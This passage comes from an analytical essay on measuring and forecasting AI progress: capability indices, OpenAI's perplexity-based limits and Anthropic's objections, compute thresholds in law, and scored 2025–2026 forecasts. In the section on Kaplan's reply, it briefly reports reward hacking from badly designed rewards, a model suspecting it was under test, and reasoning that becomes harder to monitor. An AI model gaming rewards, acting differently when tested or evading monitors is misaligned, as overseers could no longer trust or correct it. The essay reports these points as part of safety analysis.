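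This estimate is twice the 3x a year that Alexander used to correct the biological anchors forecast, but the plausible range runs from 1x to 50x. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the figure is far higher when measured by later models that match an earlier one. A commenter objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

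### What a single number hides

A single number can hide differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two numbers for each model accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first roughly matches the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it is high for models that, like many of Anthropic's, are strong at programming but weak at images and mathematics.

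Two models can have the same index score even if one is better at programming and the other at images, so the score wouldn't help a software company much in choosing between them. The index also leaves out speed and price, and Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of the work that people pay for. No particular score therefore corresponds to doing a job well. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will do a job well would have to guess what score that requires, as users of METR's trend guess a time horizon.

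### Perplexity

OpenAI prefers a measure that needs no benchmarks. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity measures how well it predicts a text it has not seen. If the model gave the N tokens that actually occurred probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of 0.22 and a perplexity of 1.25. Lower values are better, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

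Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that the other techniques mainly put it to use. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on 22 November to support the case for a shared measure. Unlike a benchmark, perplexity doesn't saturate quickly, and it might give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

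OpenAI's loss figures show a very different history from the index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The index was rising faster than before during much of that period. Someone who followed only perplexity would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models, and would date the acceleration almost two years later than someone who followed the index.

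The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little test data.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

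OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss kept falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the next models would enter Pachocki's range in about two and a half months and leave it in four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, they would enter it in 17 months and leave it in 28.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity as a possible measure. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control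 even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

However, a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show how a model compares with people, so to apply the proposal, someone would have to establish which abilities, relative to people, come with which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That seems right if each company can loosen its own limit, but less so if others have to agree that the safeguards work.

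### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The table combines the two companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the index, as 机器之心 reports them.

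| Model | Loss, in the company's own units | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. The table also shows that the models with much lower losses are much more capable, so loss is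 still informative about large differences, but not about the smaller ones that determine whether a particular model is over a limit.

He also thinks a loss limit would be easy to game. A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or by training partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To get a worse score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and auditors could detect misreporting more easily than a manipulated loss.

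Companies can't directly compare their models' losses, because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different text. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 18, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 30. Their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.7. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic also tests on different text, and even its first Claude model, with a loss of 0.313, would have broken a limit of 0.7. Measuring loss per character on the same text for every model would solve this problem but not the other two.

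Kaplan's third objection is about safety. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would probably apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave or to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and then ran automated audits on them. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence, because Fable was the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

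However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models monitoring them will also improve. That might be true, but a limit on pretraining would at least slow the problem while researchers look for a better monitor.

The two companies disagree less than they seem to in the exchange, since Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures.

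### Training-compute thresholds in law

Existing laws mostly base their thresholds on the number of operations used in training. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

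Researchers had warned about this approach for some time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws built around larger pretraining runs would fit poorly once companies relied on models reasoning during use. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that a computing operation used to train a model to reason can improve it more than one used for pretraining.

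Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish then disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Fable, may have used more. Even so, several highly capable models apparently fell below the legal threshold.

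A fixed number of operations can train a more capable model every year. If the operations needed to train a given model fall by a factor of 6 each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If they fall by a factor of 3, it will take 25 months. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. But lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets only one or two years of these efficiency gains.

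The disclosure is also a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating data. A treaty could therefore limit a company's total computing power, even if the size of its largest training run no longer reliably indicates what its models can do.

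### When a threshold triggers a duty

A threshold in a forecast can be rough, because a forecaster who chooses the wrong capability score for a milestone can revise the predicted date, and nobody trains a model differently to make the forecast come true. A legal threshold changes what companies have to do, which gives them a reason to stay just below it, so the measure has to remain accurate when they try.

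| Measure | When the developer knows it | How a strong model could stay under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms or data |
| Perplexity | After pretraining | Heavier reinforcement learning, or a deliberately worse loss |
| Capability index | After training | Misreported results, or tests with a weaker set-up |

The measures that best describe capability are the last to become available. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before a developer starts training, but by the time a developer has an index score, the model exists and staff may already be using it for research. A law could use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what they must do next.

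Measurement error also matters more when a score triggers a duty than when it is used in a forecast. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro was almost seven points wide, about the same as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's unreleased model. A forecaster can turn that interval into a range of dates, but a regulator with a limit of 155 has to decide whether a model at 154 is over it. The regulator could use the top of the interval if missing a dangerous model would be worse than delaying a safe one.

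The scale must also stay the same for everyone, which is harder to ensure with an index than with a count of operations. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. A change like that would alter a trend line only slightly, as METR's new version did, but it could move a company across a legal limit.

Developers could agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 and check their safeguards even if nothing special happens at that value. They would also need to agree on what would let them continue. Pachocki's example of such a condition, a successor to today's monitors, is itself a milestone, and without written criteria developers could disagree about whether they had reached it, just as they disagree about AGI.

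## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored

Nobody can score most AGI forecasts yet, because their dates are still in the future. But many forecasters also predicted measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed.

### A survey about 2025

The publication AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast how AI would change during 2025. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, much earlier than researchers did in the AI Impacts surveys.

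Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column shows how often those ranges contained it.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
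| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly good. But models had already earned much of the final score when the year began, and the forecasts look less good when judged on predicted gains. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected a gain of 16 percentage points, and models gained 9. On Cybench, a hacking test, they expected a gain of 27 points, and models gained 47. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores.

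The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among people who answered afterwards.

The largest error was in revenue. AI Digest had given respondents an outdated starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. The public worried about technology much less than respondents had expected.

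AI Digest also asked four yes/no questions, each about whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating in a particular area. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

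### Forecasts for 2026

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd estimated that developments company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. That error is small for a near-term product, but if the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in three years, AGI would arrive in three to nine years.

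Todd's own forecasts were higher than most. After joining LEAP in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so LEAP's panelists could have made much better forecasts with the information available.

Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. They scored 53% a year before that. He gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

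Revenue again grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario projected revenue of only $38 billion for its largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high, since Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in late summer.

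The most striking error about a yes/no event was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI model's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. This was a milestone forecast, but its target was clear enough to score.

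Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and there have been none.

### Tournament questions from 2022

Some older forecasts have also reached their deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

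| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

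Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such a rule predicts both well. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that even the median beat the rule.

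The AI experts' advantage over superforecasters may not hold in general. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran earlier contests on MATH, MMLU and other benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that both groups underestimated progress in those contests too, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the experts did worse than the forecasters.

The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar, who described the AI timelines questions with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. Bostrom's opinion is an odd substitute for AGI, but it is clear whose judgment will settle the question in 2030.

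### "AGI 2027"

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions from the October 2026 edition of Benaich's annual AI review. Most describe a specific event, such as Visa or Mastercard adopting a rule about who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027," and the page gives no definition of AGI, no test for it and no judge.

The year is also unclear. Benaich grades each set of predictions in the next edition, and the 2026 edition came out on 8 October. If the 2027 edition appears at the same time of year, Benaich will have to grade the prediction with almost three months of 2027 left.

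The report has a better record of grading its own predictions than most forecasters do. Benaich has published grades for 69 earlier predictions, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. One miss was a prediction that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on advertising through agents would reach $5 billion. People did buy things through agents, but Benaich acknowledged that there was no evidence of sales on that scale. Benaich graded a 2018 prediction that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion" as partly right, commenting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

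In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, Lee (2026) asks whether the "AGI 2027" prediction can be graded. Lee found no definition or calculation behind it, only the explanation that AI is improving very fast. Lee contrasts this with LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected the time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before that survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so it was clear almost immediately that the forecast was probably too low.

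Lee also considers two defences of the prediction. The first is that it may be more of a slogan for the report than a serious measurement. The second is that leaving AGI undefined may be more honest than implying an agreed definition, because the definition largely determines the date, as LEAP's strict definition and median of 2050 suggest. But a forecaster who worries about choosing a definition can publish two, with a date for each. Leaving out the definition hides the disagreement, and the forecast still depends on which definition is used.

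A prediction that AGI will not arrive can be just as hard to score as one that it will. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus writes that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Unless he and Benaich agree on a test for AGI, each could claim at the end of 2027 to have been right.

### Did people with early AGI dates forecast better?

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. If an early AGI date reflected a better understanding of AI progress, people who gave one should also have been better at forecasting measurable quantities. The early group's average score was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

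The two groups did forecast differently. On FrontierMath, for example, people with earlier HLMI dates tended to predict higher scores. But higher forecasts were more accurate on some benchmarks, such as Cybench, and less accurate on others, such as SWE-bench Verified.

Nine-tenths of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so this comparison can't show how they compare with people who expect AGI in 2060 or later. The 2022 tournament included more such people. Its superforecasters had a median of 2060 for an "advanced AI" that could meet four conditions much like those on Metaculus, while its AI experts had a median of 2046. The experts also gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 25%, compared with 10% for the superforecasters.

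That pattern fits the idea that earlier dates come from a better sense of the pace of AI. However, the experts also knew more about AI, which could have improved their benchmark forecasts regardless of their beliefs about AGI. Only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risks, including AI risk.

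AI 2027 had some of the earliest dates, and its forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. Overall, progress ran at 58–66% of the scenario's pace when the predictions are grouped by category, or 84% when measured by the median of the individual predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures.

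### Which questions get scored

Several forecasts that fail together may reflect a single mistake. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models improve results in mathematics, exams and reading at once. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The actual chance is somewhere in between, so the four surprises are much weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem. Epoch AI also found that models' scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tended to rise together.

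Early reviews are also biased towards finding that forecasters underestimated progress. Suppose one forecast of a benchmark score for the end of 2026 is far too low and another is far too high. By September, models may have passed the low forecast, which proves it wrong, but the high one can't be ruled out until the end of the year. Todd's review came out in October, when forecasts that were too low could already have failed but those that were too high, possibly including his own revenue forecast, were still open. Questions about when something will happen have the same bias. The Olympiad question had an answer in 2025 only because AI won gold. Otherwise it would have stayed open, and nobody would have recorded that some participants were too optimistic.

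This bias does not explain every underestimate. The AI Digest survey's questions had fixed deadlines, and respondents still underestimated revenue by almost half. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was so far below the outcome that waiting until December to score it could not make it accurate.

Forecasting results also depend on who chooses the questions. AI Digest picked benchmarks related to AI research, an area that companies were working hard to improve. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including one that AI agents would remain unreliable. This is compatible with Todd's review, because a forecaster can be right about what AI still can't do reliably while others underestimate how fast its benchmark scores and revenue are growing.

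### From benchmarks to AGI

Saturation can make a bad forecast look good. Todd forecast that models would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. By late 2026 they had already reached 94%, so the forecast looked far too slow, but it would look perfect to anyone who checked only in 2030 and found a score of 97%. Forecasting when models will reach a given score avoids this problem, although it turns the benchmark into a milestone. A score of 94% is also not enough to tell whether a model is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

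High benchmark scores have sometimes come with broader ability. AI came close to the top score on FrontierMath around the time OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having original mathematical insights.

By the end of 2025, a model had scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, above the level that human experts had set. Yet on Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. Epoch AI had warned that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research, which involves huge amounts of code and many tasks at once. Claude's share rose quickly after February, so the RE-Bench score may have been an early sign of automation, but it was a poor measure of how much automation had already happened.

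Underestimating benchmark scores therefore does not by itself show that a forecaster's AGI date was too late, because AGI may also require reliable work on long projects, or robots. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by 2026 were correct, which gives this view some support.

The errors are still evidence that the date was too late if the same beliefs about the pace of AI produced both forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is on a fast path, with a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, and a 70% chance that it is on a slow path, with a 10% chance of AGI by then. The overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 25%. A model then gets a benchmark score that was 40% likely on the fast path and 10% likely on the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the fast path is now 63% likely, and the chance of AGI by 2035 rises to 42%.

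If the forecaster thinks AGI depends entirely on something benchmarks don't measure, AGI has the same 25% chance on both paths, and the score doesn't change the AGI forecast. Most people's views probably fall between these cases. The same reasoning applies when progress is slow. Greenblatt revised his timeline in 2025 because progress had been slower than the fastest case he had considered.

Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because customers are paying for something they want to use. AI Digest's respondents gave early dates for HLMI, but even they expected only about half the revenue that companies reached. Anyone who still expects AGI to arrive late needs to explain how AI can sell so well and yet be far from doing most work. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular forecasting tournaments on events six to 24 months away, which would let these people state in advance what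 they expect to see.
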